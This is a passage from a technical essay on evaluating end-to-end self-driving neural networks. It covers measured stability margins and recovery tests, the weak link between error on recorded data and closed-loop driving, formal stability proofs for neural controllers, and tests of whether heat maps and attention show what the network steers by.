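A frequency sweep accounts for the network's memory and delay better than a single shifted frame does. The simulator breaks the feedback loop by drawing the view from a car that weaves gently along a straight road regardless of the network's commands. The engineer records the size and timing of the network's corrections, then repeats the test with faster and slower weaves.

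Such a test gives the phase margin almost directly. The margin is measured at the frequency where the network's curvature wave is exactly as large as the wave that would keep the car weaving by itself. Under the lane-keeping equations, the car contributes a lag of exactly 180°, so the phase margin is the angle by which the network's correction leads the offset. For the lane keeper, this frequency is 0.93 radians per second, or one weave every 6.8 s. A 0.2 m weave at that frequency produces a curvature wave of 0.00019 per metre, which peaks 65° (1.2 s) before the offset does, so the phase margin is 65°. The lead would be larger if the network used its memory to judge how fast the car was drifting, and smaller if its processing were slow.

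Engineers have made this kind of measurement on other neural controllers. *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (2025) contains Bode plots, which show the size and lag of a response at each frequency, for a network that imitates a manufacturer's own controller. Below 1 Hz, the network and the manufacturer's controller both had very little lag, but the network was slightly less robust overall. Researchers do not seem to have published an equivalent plot for an end-to-end driving network.

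### Offsets, kicks and delays

The closest published data come from tests that disturb the car and then let the network keep driving. Gao and colleagues released cars 25 m before the junctions in HUGSIM with a sideways offset of 0.5 m, a heading error of 3° or a speed error of 1 m/s. The heading and speed errors had mostly disappeared by 10 m before the junction. At the junction entry, 19 per cent of the sideways offset remained for a version of openpilot's Cinque network that the team had retrained to make turns, 67 per cent for AutoVLA, and 37 to 51 per cent for four others.

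These figures can be converted into a rough gain. Under the lane-keeping equations, the offset shrinks with distance in the same way at every speed, and the lane keeper would still have 90 per cent of its offset after 25 m. With the same damping ratio, its k_y would have to be about 8 times as large to leave only half the offset, and about 20 times as large to leave 19 per cent. So on the approach to a junction, most of these networks, together with the simulator's controller, steer back much more firmly than a controller designed for gentle corrections on a motorway. The estimate has to assume a damping ratio because one reading per run is not enough to separate the offset gain from the heading gain. A fit to the full recovery curve could separate them.

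The response was much weaker inside the junction. Gao and colleagues replaced the plan for half a second with one that pointed too far toward the inside of the turn, then gave control back. This left the car turned by 3–6° and displaced by at most 0.1 m. After this disturbance, garage failed 6 of the 16 turns it normally passed, and the retrained openpilot network failed 11 of 27. Neither network's first plan after the disturbance steered back, whereas the lane keeper would have started to correct at once.

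The 4° rotations described earlier were one of three sizes tested. After a 2° rotation toward the inside of the turn, garage failed 1 of 17 turns and the retrained network failed 1 of 27. After a 6° rotation, garage failed 4 and the retrained network failed 6. These results give an empirical tolerance in degrees, which is the closest these tests come to a margin. They show the share of turns that fail at each size, but they don't establish a size below which no turn will fail.

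Delay can be tested the same way. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, Weng and Yun (2026) added delay to networks that turn one camera image into a driving command in the CARLA simulator. The networks completed 92 to 100 per cent of their routes with up to 100 ms of added delay, but at most 8 per cent with 200 ms.

This looks like a delay margin between 0.1 and 0.2 s, far below the lane keeper's 1.2 s, but the figure comes from 12 runs per setting and reflects more than the loop's stability. For delays of 100 ms or more, Weng and Yun lengthened the interval between commands to match the delay, so at 200 ms the network issued only five commands a second. Holding each command for 200 ms adds roughly another 100 ms of average lag. Their town routes also included traffic, so a car could fail by braking late even if it never weaved.

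Delay has more effect at higher speeds. The lane keeper's critical frequency is proportional to speed, so a delay that adds 16° of phase lag at 30 m/s adds only 8° at 15 m/s. Tampuu (2023), in *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving*, studied this effect with one-tenth-scale model cars and warned that a test at a safe low speed can make a good network look poor, because the right moment to steer depends on speed. Tampuu compensated for the delay, rather than shortening it, by changing the commands that the network learned to copy, which in control terms adds phase lead through the training data.

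### comma.ai's closed-loop tests

comma.ai used a recovery-from-offset test to choose how to train openpilot. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* compares three policies in MetaDrive, a simulator with simple computer graphics. All of them consist of an image encoder followed by a small network that reads its output over the last two seconds and commands a curvature and an acceleration. They differ in how comma.ai trained the small network. One learned only from recordings of human driving. The other two drove in simulation and learned from the states they got themselves into, one in the geometric simulator and one in the world model.

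In 24 scenarios on straights and bends, the car started with a small offset and had to settle where a human would drive. In another 20, it had to complete a lane change. comma.ai also measured each policy's average path error on 1,500 recorded segments held out of training.

| Training | Settled in lane | Completed lane change | Error on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
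| Own driving, geometric simulator | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| Own driving, world model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The policy with the lowest error on recordings drove by far the worst. The two successful policies had not simply learned the flaws of their own simulators, because MetaDrive's images look nothing like the training data. But the test is pass or fail. comma.ai plots the recoveries over about 30 seconds but doesn't report a damping ratio or a margin. An engineer could estimate the damping ratio from the plots.

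comma.ai then gave both successful policies to a group of 500 users for about two months. Drivers had openpilot switched on for 48 per cent of the distance with the first and 52 per cent with the second. This shows that both were usable, but it also depends on where people drove and how much they trusted the system.

### How training noise sets the gains

During simulated training, comma.ai puts a model of the car between the policy's command and the car's movement, and varies that model at random to imitate delayed steering, wind and other disturbances. In earlier versions, the simulated car started in a disturbed state. Since *openpilot 0.10.3*, each run starts undisturbed and the noise develops from there, because training in the world model required it.

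Good human driving contains very little information about the gains, because a good driver rarely needs them. Disturbances in the training data add that information. Suppose a network has learned the lane keeper's response to offset but not to heading. On recordings of a driver whose heading wanders by 0.2°, the missing gain causes a curvature error of about 0.0001 per metre, which is small enough to be lost among other errors. If the training images include heading errors of 3°, the same fault causes an error of 0.0015 per metre, which is 15 times as large and adds 225 times as much to a squared-error loss.

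An experiment in *Lao Siji* supports this. The network's training data included 70,000 recorded frames redrawn with a heading error of a few degrees or an offset of up to a metre, and the target was the human's path. Without these frames, the network's closed-loop score on AlpaSim fell by 0.063 from 0.907, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the samples in which a teacher program corrected the network's own mistakes lowered the score by 0.117.

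The tolerance may not extend far beyond the disturbances in the training data. When Gao and colleagues trained their retrained openpilot network further on examples of cars pushed off their line at junctions, it completed 23 of 27 turns with such a push. A control version, trained for the same length of time without the new data, completed 14. On turns without a push, the new version did no better than the control on AlpaSim and Odyssey, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower.

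They explained this by measuring a local gain, much as in the procedure above but with the route as the input. When they moved the route line given to the network sideways by 1.75 m, the new version's plan moved by 38 per cent of that distance and the control's by 17 per cent. The new version had learned to find its way back by following the route line, which on Odyssey often lies outside the lane at corners. It managed 2 of 12 Odyssey turns that the network had driven cleanly before the extra training, but 11 when given an accurate route. The turns are few and come from one training run. Even so, measuring the gain led them to a fault that the push test, on which this version did well, had not revealed.

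### Why error on recorded data is no substitute

Measuring gains takes a simulator and a good deal of work, whereas the error on recorded driving is very easy to calculate. The main theoretical objection to relying on that error is that mistakes compound. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the standard analysis in 2010. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in situations the expert would reach. The first mistake can come at any of T steps, and in the worst case the imitator gets every later step wrong too. On average, it could therefore take up to about T²ε more bad steps than the expert, instead of Tε if one mistake didn't lead to others. A network that makes 20 decisions a second and errs once in 10,000 decisions would make 0.12 mistakes on average in a one-minute drive, but the bound allows 144 bad steps, and four times as many in a two-minute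 drive.

For steering, the worst case is more severe than the quadratic bound, which assumes that an imitator can usually choose exactly the expert's action. This is possible for chess moves, but no network reproduces a steering angle exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that in some control problems the imitator's error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system is stable both by itself and under the expert's control. In these problems, the recordings fit two possible systems, and an imitator that copies the expert well makes at least one of them unstable. The result covers any smooth, deterministic imitator trained only on the expert's data, but it is a worst case and does not show that a particular driving network behaves this way. They also proved that plain imitation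 avoids the problem if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out, which fits the arithmetic above.

Exponential growth is a sign of an unstable control loop. The network with no heading response behaves this way, even though its error on recordings was only 0.0001 per metre. With a delay of 0.3 s, its weaves double in size about every 13 seconds.

Experiments suggest the same. Felipe Codevilla and colleagues reported in 2018 that error on recorded data predicts driving quality only weakly. Aidla (2022), in *Comparing Output Modalities in End-to-End Driving*, tested this with a real car on a 10 km gravel rally stage in Estonia. On recordings, three networks that output a steering angle had an average error of 7.2°, and three that output a path had an average error of 11.0° after their paths were converted to steering angles. But the path networks drove 2,506 m per intervention by the safety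 driver, compared with 1,488 m for the steering networks. The path networks recovered better from bad positions, although they steered less smoothly. Aidla ran all the tests at half the speed of a human driver because, at full speed, the controller that followed the paths made the car oscillate.

Among the three steering networks, lower error went with a longer distance per intervention. Three networks are very few, but other evidence suggests that the error is more useful for comparing versions of one design than for comparing different designs. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports that a team at Waymo found a regular relationship between error and driving performance as it scaled up a single family of networks, but that the relationship broke down between families. Across seven different designs, the rank correlation between path error and closed-loop driving score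 was −0.36. The negative sign is expected, since lower error should go with a higher score, but with seven designs a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance. The relationship can also fail within one design. In the experiments for *Lao Siji*, a version trained longer on recordings had the lowest path error of its group but caused the most additional crashes and road departures in closed loop.

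A low path error may not require a camera. Zhiqi Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small network given only the car's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration, could match the best published path errors on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings. Most of the time a car continues its present motion, so a path that extends this motion lands close to the human driver's. Such a network has local gains of zero for offset and heading, because moving the car in the scene changes none of its inputs.

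Newer benchmarks reduce this problem but do not remove it. Gao and colleagues found that about half of the turns in NAVSIM's test set begin with the car already turning, and that every network they tested continued the turn in at least 99 per cent of those cases. When they removed garage's route information, its NAVSIM score fell by less than half a point out of 100. In closed loop, the same change reduced the share of turns it made by 7 to 29 percentage points.

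Recent work has identified further causes of the gap. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports that SimLingo, a camera-based driving network, came much closer to collisions when it drove itself than the cars in its training data ever did, and that training on its own drives raised its Bench2Drive score by 5.3 points. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points to the network's paths. Scoring by position does not check whether a car could physically drive a path, so a path can pass close to every recorded position and still be hard for a controller to follow. The car could then drive badly even if the network's gains were adequate.

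## Can a loop that contains a network be proved stable?

A stability proof, unlike a set of measured gains, has to cover every state in some range, including states nobody tested. Researchers usually replace the network with a simpler model whose possible outputs include every output the network could produce. If the car stays stable under all of those outputs, it is also stable under the network. The proof can fail even when the network is stable, because the simpler model may allow outputs the network never produces. Most of the work is in keeping the model close enough to the network for the proof to succeed.

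### Bounding the largest gain

The simplest replacement is a single number, the network's Lipschitz constant. It is the largest possible ratio of a change in the network's output to the change in input that caused it, or the worst-case gain over all inputs.

The small-gain theorem can prove a loop stable from this number. Suppose the network enlarges a signal by at most a factor of L, and the rest of the loop by at most a factor of g. A disturbance that travels once around the loop returns at no more than L × g times its original size. If L × g is below 1, the disturbance shrinks on every trip and the loop is stable.

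The exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is hard to calculate, but an upper bound is easy. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Common activation functions, the nonlinear functions applied after each matrix, never increase the distance between two inputs. The product of the norms is therefore an upper bound. For four layers of norm 3, it is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

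If the largest gain an engineer measures is near 2, the true constant lies between about 2 and 81. The bound is usually loose because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction. Suppose one layer triples the first of two numbers and cuts the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they multiply both numbers by 0.3, but the product of the layers' norms is 9. With a bound of 81, the theorem requires the rest of the loop to have a gain below 0.012. If the true constant were 2, a gain below 0.5 would be enough.

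The theorem also ignores the sign and timing of the correction, so it cannot prove even the lane keeper stable. A steady curvature moves a car ever further sideways, so the car alone has unlimited gain at low frequencies. A standard remedy is to write the network's command as the lane keeper's command plus a remainder. The car and the lane keeper then form the rest of the loop. With no delay, they turn a steady curvature error of 0.0004 per metre into an offset of one metre, and their gain is no higher than this at any frequency, to within a fraction of a per cent.

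The loop is therefore stable if the remainder responds to offset with a gain below about 0.0004 per m². This limit equals k_y because a remainder of that size could cancel the lane keeper's response to offset. A true gain of 0.0001 per m² would be well below the limit. But if the calculated bound on that gain were 40 times too high, like a bound of 81 on a gain of 2, it would be ten times the limit and the proof would fail.

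Another weakness of the bound for a camera network is that it covers every possible pixel change, including patterns no road could produce. The network may respond to some of these patterns far more strongly than to a sideways shift of the car.

### Enclosing each neuron between two lines

A tighter method keeps the network's matrices and simplifies only its activation functions. It relies on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. For the lane keeper, V = 0.36y² + (y′)², which resembles the energy of a weight on a spring, nearly qualifies. The equation of motion gives V′ = −1.68(y′)², so V never rises and stops falling only when the car has no sideways speed. The car cannot stay at zero sideways speed unless it is at the lane centre. This proves stability without solving for the car's path.

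Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, search for such a function when the controller is a network. Their networks use tanh, an S-shaped activation function whose curve always lies between a horizontal line and a line of slope 1 through the origin. The region between two such lines is a sector. With slopes α and β, the inequality

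(φ(x) − αx)·(βx − φ(x)) ≥ 0

holds for every function φ inside it. This is a quadratic constraint. If the neuron's input stays between −0.6 and 0.6, the lower line can have a slope of 0.895 instead of 0, so the constraint fixes the neuron's output to within about 10 per cent.

A semidefinite programme, a type of optimisation over matrices that standard software can solve, is then used to find a quadratic Lyapunov function. The function must fall at every time step for all activation functions that fit the sectors, and it must keep the neurons' inputs within the assumed range. If the search succeeds, it yields an ellipsoid of starting states from which the system is certain to settle. This ellipsoid lies inside the region of attraction, the set of all states from which the system settles. Assuming a wider input range allows a larger ellipsoid but makes the sectors looser, and if the range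 is too wide, no solution exists.

In one of their examples, Yin and colleagues use a network to steer a car on a straight road at 28 m/s (101 km/h). The network has two layers of 32 neurons and about 1,200 weights. Its inputs are the car's distance from the lane edge, its heading error and the rates of change of both. They trained the network by reinforcement learning on roads with bends as tight as 200 m in radius. They limited the steering angle to 30° and assumed that the steering system could distort the command by up to 10 per cent in any fixed, linear way.

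The proof succeeded. Adding constraints on the slope of each activation function, which link one time step to the next, enlarged the ellipsoid's volume by about 85 per cent (calculated from the reported determinants). The widest input range for which a proof existed also grew, from 0.67 to 1.4.

The 10 per cent allowance covers a steering gain that is a tenth too high or too low, or a phase lag of up to about 6°. These errors are much smaller than the lane keeper's margins, but Yin and colleagues chose the figure and did not look for the largest error the loop could tolerate. The method does tend to underestimate that limit. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses similar constraints to design controllers and acknowledges that they are conservative.

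### Training the proof with the controller

A quadratic Lyapunov function may not exist for a network that has already been trained, or may cover only a tiny region. Yang, Dai and colleagues therefore train the controller and the Lyapunov function together in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024). The Lyapunov function can itself be a small network, built so that it is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere.

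During training, a fast search looks for states where V fails to fall, and the training corrects both functions at those states. The search can miss some of these states, so a verifier checks the result after training. For every state in a chosen box, it must prove either that V falls by a set fraction in the next step and the system stays in the box, or that V exceeds a threshold ρ. If this holds, the system is certain to reach its goal from any state in the box where V is below ρ.

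The verifier is a program called α,β-CROWN. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how it handles infinitely many states. The program bounds each nonlinear step above and below with linear functions, then carries these bounds through the whole calculation, which includes the controller, the equations of motion and V. For example, the activation function ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. For inputs x from −1 to 1, its output lies between 0 and (x + 1)/2. If the resulting bounds are too loose to settle the question, the program splits the box of states and tries again. In the ReLU example, splitting the interval at zero makes the bounds exact, because the function is a straight line on each half. A graphics processor can check tens of thousands of such pieces at once.

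Yang and colleagues verified the stability of a path-following vehicle whose neural controller had four layers of eight neurons in 39 seconds. Verification took 1.1 hours for a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables, and 8.9 hours for a similar drone that sensed its surroundings through six lidar beams. The proof for the lidar drone also had to cover the errors of a network that estimated the drone's state, which brought the total to eight dimensions. Yang and colleagues name handling images as a goal for future work.

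Later methods are faster. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, 2024) reports that making the verifier's bounds part of the training cut the time for the lidar drone by a factor of more than 11 and enlarged the certified region 164-fold. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) reports training a controller for a drone with ten state variables in under ten minutes. The controller was verified for a related property, contraction, which means that any two nearby trajectories draw together.

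Size still limits these methods. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) produced a working controller for a twelve-dimensional drone, but its verifier already had difficulty with six dimensions, where most of the evidence came from simulation. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proved that checking a Lyapunov function made of ReLU neurons is co-NP-complete, so no method can be fast on every case unless P = NP, an open question in computer science. Some cases can still be checked quickly. The *Hyperlyve* program divides the state space into regions where the Lyapunov network is exactly linear and checks each one separately. It certified a ten-dimensional epidemic model, which has no controller, in 77 seconds including training.

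Yarbrough and colleagues' robot-arm example shows why the final check matters. The arm has four state variables, and its controller has four layers of 64 neurons. Late in training, a candidate Lyapunov function was wrong in only one of roughly 3,000 regions, an error that random tests could easily have missed. They found it in 13 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes and another leading verifier had not found it after an hour. After further training, they certified the arm.

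### Following every possible state

Reachability analysis can show that a system is safe without a Lyapunov function. It starts with a set of states, calculates a set that is certain to contain every possible next state, and repeats. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for every step calculated. If the sets also stop changing, it is safe at every later step too.

The main difficulty is that small overestimates accumulate. Suppose a car is within 1 m of the lane centre and its controller halves the offset at each step. After one step, the true range is ±0.5 m. A program that bounds the correction separately from the offset calculates a range of ±0.5 m for the correction, and adding this to the original offset gives ±1.5 m. The calculated range therefore grows at each step, even though the true range shrinks. Splitting the starting range into smaller cells or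 tracking how the correction depends on the offset reduces the error, but both take more computation.

### No equation for a camera

The controllers described so far receive either a few numbers, such as offset and heading, or lidar distances that simple geometry can predict, whereas a driving network receives an image. The equations of motion predict where the car will be after a steering command, but no equation predicts the image the camera will record there, because it also depends on paint, shadows, weather and other traffic.

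Verifiers can check that a small change to each pixel of one image will not alter the steering much. This covers sensor noise in that image, but not changes to the scene such as a skid mark or a lower sun. To cover those, an engineer would have to define the set of all images that look like a road. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), geometric models of the camera work for structured scenes such as runways and marked lanes but struggle elsewhere. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that few studies deal with camera images directly.

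In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a generative network. Their test case was a Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s in a flight simulator, with a camera on its wing. A separate small network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A conventional rule then sets the steering by multiplying these estimates by 0.74 and 0.44, gains that an engineer can read.

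Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 images from a 200 m stretch of one runway and used them to train a generator, a network that produces a plausible image for a given position and heading. Two extra inputs account for other differences between images, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. They then joined the generator to the aircraft's network. The combined network takes these four numbers and outputs a position and heading estimate, so the image becomes an internal step that a verifier can handle.

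They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells (128 × 128). For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause, and the equations of motion gave the cells the aircraft could reach next. The aircraft was certain to stay on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as its heading error was reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for some cells near the edge where the aircraft pointed outwards. If the aircraft started within 10 m of the centreline and 10° of the right heading, the set of reachable states shrank to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and then stopped changing.

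Making this tractable required large simplifications. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that Katz and colleagues reduced 200 × 360 pixel colour images to 8 × 16 grey ones and replaced their original generator with a simpler network that imitated it. They also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs because the generator drew flawed images near the limits.

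The guarantee holds for every image the generator can produce, so it depends on whether the generator covers what the camera will see. To test this, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator could make. In the worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. The generator therefore covers the collected images well, but those images came from one part of one simulated runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for later work.

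### The largest driving loops so far

The most realistic recent proof for camera-based driving concerns emergency braking. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) study a simulated car approaching a stationary obstacle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 image, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. They divide the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

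For each cell, they first simulate thousands of approaches to look for a crash. If they find none, they calculate which states can be reached from the start. If that is inconclusive, they work backwards from the collision to calculate which states can lead to it. If the two sets do not overlap, no crash is possible.

Using grey images from an existing generator, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. The simulated car can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s², so from just under a third of the starting states even full braking could not prevent a crash. Most of the crashes are therefore not evidence of a fault in the networks.

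For colour images, they trained a new generator with about 29,000 weights that takes the height of the sun as an input. The proof therefore covers lighting from a sun on the horizon to one directly overhead. After 550 hours of computation on graphics processors, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. Another 1,825 remained open, nearly all of them not yet analysed. They estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 hours.

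The two braking networks have about 220,000 weights between them. openpilot's Cinque has about 369 million, roughly 1,700 times as many. Its task is also much harder, since it has to steer as well as brake, on any road and in traffic. Even the small driving network mentioned earlier has 51,084 input values, 17 times as many as a 32 × 32 colour image.

The computation needed to verify a network grows quickly with its size, especially if it uses attention, the operation by which transformers relate parts of an image. Akinwande and colleagues spent ten hours of computation on each of three networks that estimate distance. In that time they verified 120 cells with a convolutional network of 98,000 weights, 55 with an attention network of similar size, and 10 with an attention network of 1.73 million weights. The largest network was the hardest to verify but also the most accurate, with an average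 error of 0.17 m compared with 0.38 m for the others.

Researchers do not seem to have published a stability proof for a full-size end-to-end driving network. The networks they can verify are closer in size to the small network in openpilot's torque controller for the Chevrolet Bolt. That network also needs no camera image, so a proof for the control layer below the driving network looks much more feasible.

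### What the proofs assume

A proof about a network holds only for the model of the world it uses, and the same is true of a classical margin.

| | Model of the motion | What the controller receives | Error the result allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeper's margins | linear, constant speed, 0.3 s delay | exact offset and heading | gain up to 5.9 times as high, or 49° more lag |
| Steering network at 28 m/s | linear tyres, constant speed, straight road | exact offset, heading and their rates | 10 per cent distortion of the steering |
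| Path-tracking network | nonlinear equations, taken as exact | exact state | none |
| Aircraft taxiing | nonlinear equations, taken as exact | any image the generator can draw | none in the motion |
| Emergency braking | fixed braking strength, taken as exact | any image the generator can draw | none in the motion |

Lyapunov and reachability proofs for networks have one clear advantage over classical margins and locally measured gains, which describe only small movements around a steady state. The proofs cover a whole region, including large errors, steering limits and all the nonlinearity in the network's response.

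But three of the four network results do not show how much model error the loop can tolerate. Doyle's regulator showed that a loop can be stable under its equations and still fail after a tiny change. An engineer can find something like a margin by adding an error to the model and repeating the proof with larger and larger errors. The largest error for which the proof succeeds is a guaranteed margin, although the true one may be greater. Li and colleagues give a version of the Lyapunov condition for this purpose. It allows a bounded disturbance to raise V at each step, as long as V's natural decrease is strong enough to keep the system inside the certified region.

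The equations can be approximations too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark that makes verification easier by replacing a drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. A proof then applies to the small network, and extending it to the drone requires a bound on the difference between the two.

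Engineers can often estimate that difference for motion by measuring a car's delay and its response to torque, as openpilot does while driving, and comparing the results with the values in the proof. The image generator is harder to check. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested theirs on simulated frames, and no formal result links it to a real camera. Engineers can compare a generator's output with images they have already collected, but a wet road at dusk may produce an image that the proof does not cover.

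## Do heat maps show what the network steers by?

A proof about a camera-based network has to cover every image the camera might record, but engineers can also ask which parts of a single image affected the steering. They usually answer with a heat map, a copy of the image in which bright colours mark the regions that a calculation rates as important. The map is easy to read because anyone can recognise the lane marking or parked car under the colour, but showing that the network uses the marked region takes a separate test.

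### PilotNet's salient objects

Nvidia's engineers drew heat maps for PilotNet, their driving network from 2016. PilotNet has nine layers. The first normalises the image by a fixed rule. The next five are convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each place. Each filter's record is called a feature map. The last three layers are fully connected and turn the final feature maps into one number, the inverse of the turning radius (the lane keeper's κ). *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a later version that outputs a path instead.

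Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, calculated their heat map from the feature maps alone. In each convolutional layer, they averaged all the feature maps into one. They enlarged the deepest layer's average to the size of the previous layer's average and multiplied the two, point by point. They repeated this with each earlier layer, enlarged the final product to the size of the input image, and scaled its values to between 0 and 1. A spot stays bright only if all five layers responded strongly there.

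The maps highlighted lane lines and the lower edges of cars, but not a nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing. On a street without markings, they highlighted parked cars, and elsewhere they highlighted the grass at the edge of the road. One map highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the team knew, was not in the training data.

This calculation leaves out the three layers that produce the steering command. A bright area shows that the filters responded there, but that response may not affect the steering.

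### Moving the pixels

Bojarski and colleagues therefore tested the maps by shifting parts of the image and measuring the change in steering. They selected every pixel above a brightness threshold, widened this salient region by 30 pixels, and shifted it sideways while the rest of the image stayed in place. Then they shifted only the background, and finally the whole image. For each size of shift, they took the median change in steering over 200 images. Shifting the salient region changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

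This is good evidence that PilotNet steered by something inside the widened regions. It is weaker evidence that PilotNet steered by the objects themselves, because a 30-pixel margin also includes much of their surroundings. A comparison with randomly chosen regions of the same size would have strengthened the test.

The test also nearly measures a gain. When a car turns by a small angle, the whole image shifts sideways by roughly that angle (in radians) times the camera's focal length (in pixels). With a focal length of 500 pixels, a one-pixel shift means a turn of 0.002 radians, and the lane keeper would respond with a curvature of 0.000056 per metre. An engineer who knew PilotNet's focal length could estimate its typical heading gain from the slope of the whole-image results, but not from the heat map.

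### Attention weights

Some networks compute a heat map as a step in producing their output. An attention mechanism gives each region of the image a weight and multiplies the region's features by it, so a region with a low weight contributes little to the next step. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) added an attention mechanism to a network with PilotNet's convolutional layers. The mechanism weights 200 regions in a 10-by-20 grid, and the weights add up to 1. Kim and Canny used about 16 hours of recorded driving, or more than 1.2 million frames, mostly from highways in clear daylight.

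Adding attention did not make the network worse at imitating human steering. On comma.ai's recordings, its average steering error was between 2.44° and 2.56°, depending on a training setting, compared with 2.54° for a PilotNet-style network without attention. The differences on two other datasets were also small.

However, attention selects regions before the later layers identify what is in them. Kim and Canny give the example of trees and bushes where road signs often stand. To remove such regions from the map, they scattered 500 random points over it, with more where attention was high, and grouped the points into clusters. They then blacked out each cluster in the image and kept it only if the steering prediction became worse. By this test, 62 per cent of the clusters in comma.ai's recordings and 58 per cent in a set from a Hyundai research centre were spurious.

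This filter can wrongly keep or discard a region. A black patch is unusual on a road, so the network may react to the patch itself rather than to the loss of what it covers. If the left and right lane lines are each enough to steer by, blacking out either one changes little, so the filter discards both.

### Removing one object at a time

A planner that receives a list of objects instead of an image avoids the problem of black patches, because an engineer can delete an object from the list. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) tested PlanT 2.0, a transformer that plans from a map and a list of boxes around nearby road users. They deleted each object in turn in more than 80,000 simulated scenes and counted it as relevant if its removal changed the planned speed by more than 2.0 m/s or moved the planned path by more than 1.5 m on average.

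They set these limits high because shuffling the same objects in the list also changed PlanT's plan. Each limit is the 99th percentile of those changes.

They then checked whether attention picked out the same objects. The table shows results for attention summed over all layers, the method PlanT's developers used.

| Scene | Relevant objects found, if there was one | Relevant objects found, if there were two | Truly relevant, when attention picked out one object |
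|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 98.3% | – | 27.9% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Single lane, junction | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, junction | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The last column uses a stricter attention threshold than the other two, so no single setting produces all of these figures. With two relevant objects, the result is about what we would expect if attention always highlighted one of them. This fits a warning in *Driving the Wrong Way* that saliency maps highlight only the most prominent of several influences.

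Attention tended to pick out the vehicle directly ahead, possibly because PlanT learned from a rule-based driver that sets its speed by that vehicle. In one junction scene, it picked out a car leaving the junction and missed another crossing PlanT's path. The last column is somewhat harsh because the limits are high, so an object that changed the speed by 1.5 m/s would count as irrelevant. But the high limits don't explain why attention missed half the objects that mattered most.

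Attention did much better in *VLG-Drive*, a camera-based planner. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide the images from three cameras into 1,530 cells, whose features the planner reads through attention. When they replaced the features of the 5 per cent of cells that received the most attention with the camera's average features, the planned positions moved by 0.717 m on average. The shift was 0.066 m for the same number of random cells and 0.0009 m for the 5 per cent that received the least attention.

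The test used only 12 scenes, but the differences are very large. The designs may explain why attention is more informative in VLG-Drive than in PlanT. VLG-Drive's planner reads the cells directly, so a cell with almost no weight can hardly affect the path. In PlanT, information passes between objects through eight layers, so one object's influence can reach the output through another. But VLG-Drive's cells come from large pre-trained networks that have already combined information from different parts of the image. So the test shows that the plan depends on a cell's features, which may partly describe something elsewhere in the scene.

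Not every developer claims that such maps show what causes the network's output. The captions in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* describe DriveSTA's attention maps as patterns of reading rather than causal contributions.

### Maps that survive a scrambled network

Many heat maps come from the pixel gradients described earlier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested these maps in two ways. They first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the image. They then trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. A map that explains what a network has learned should change substantially in both cases.

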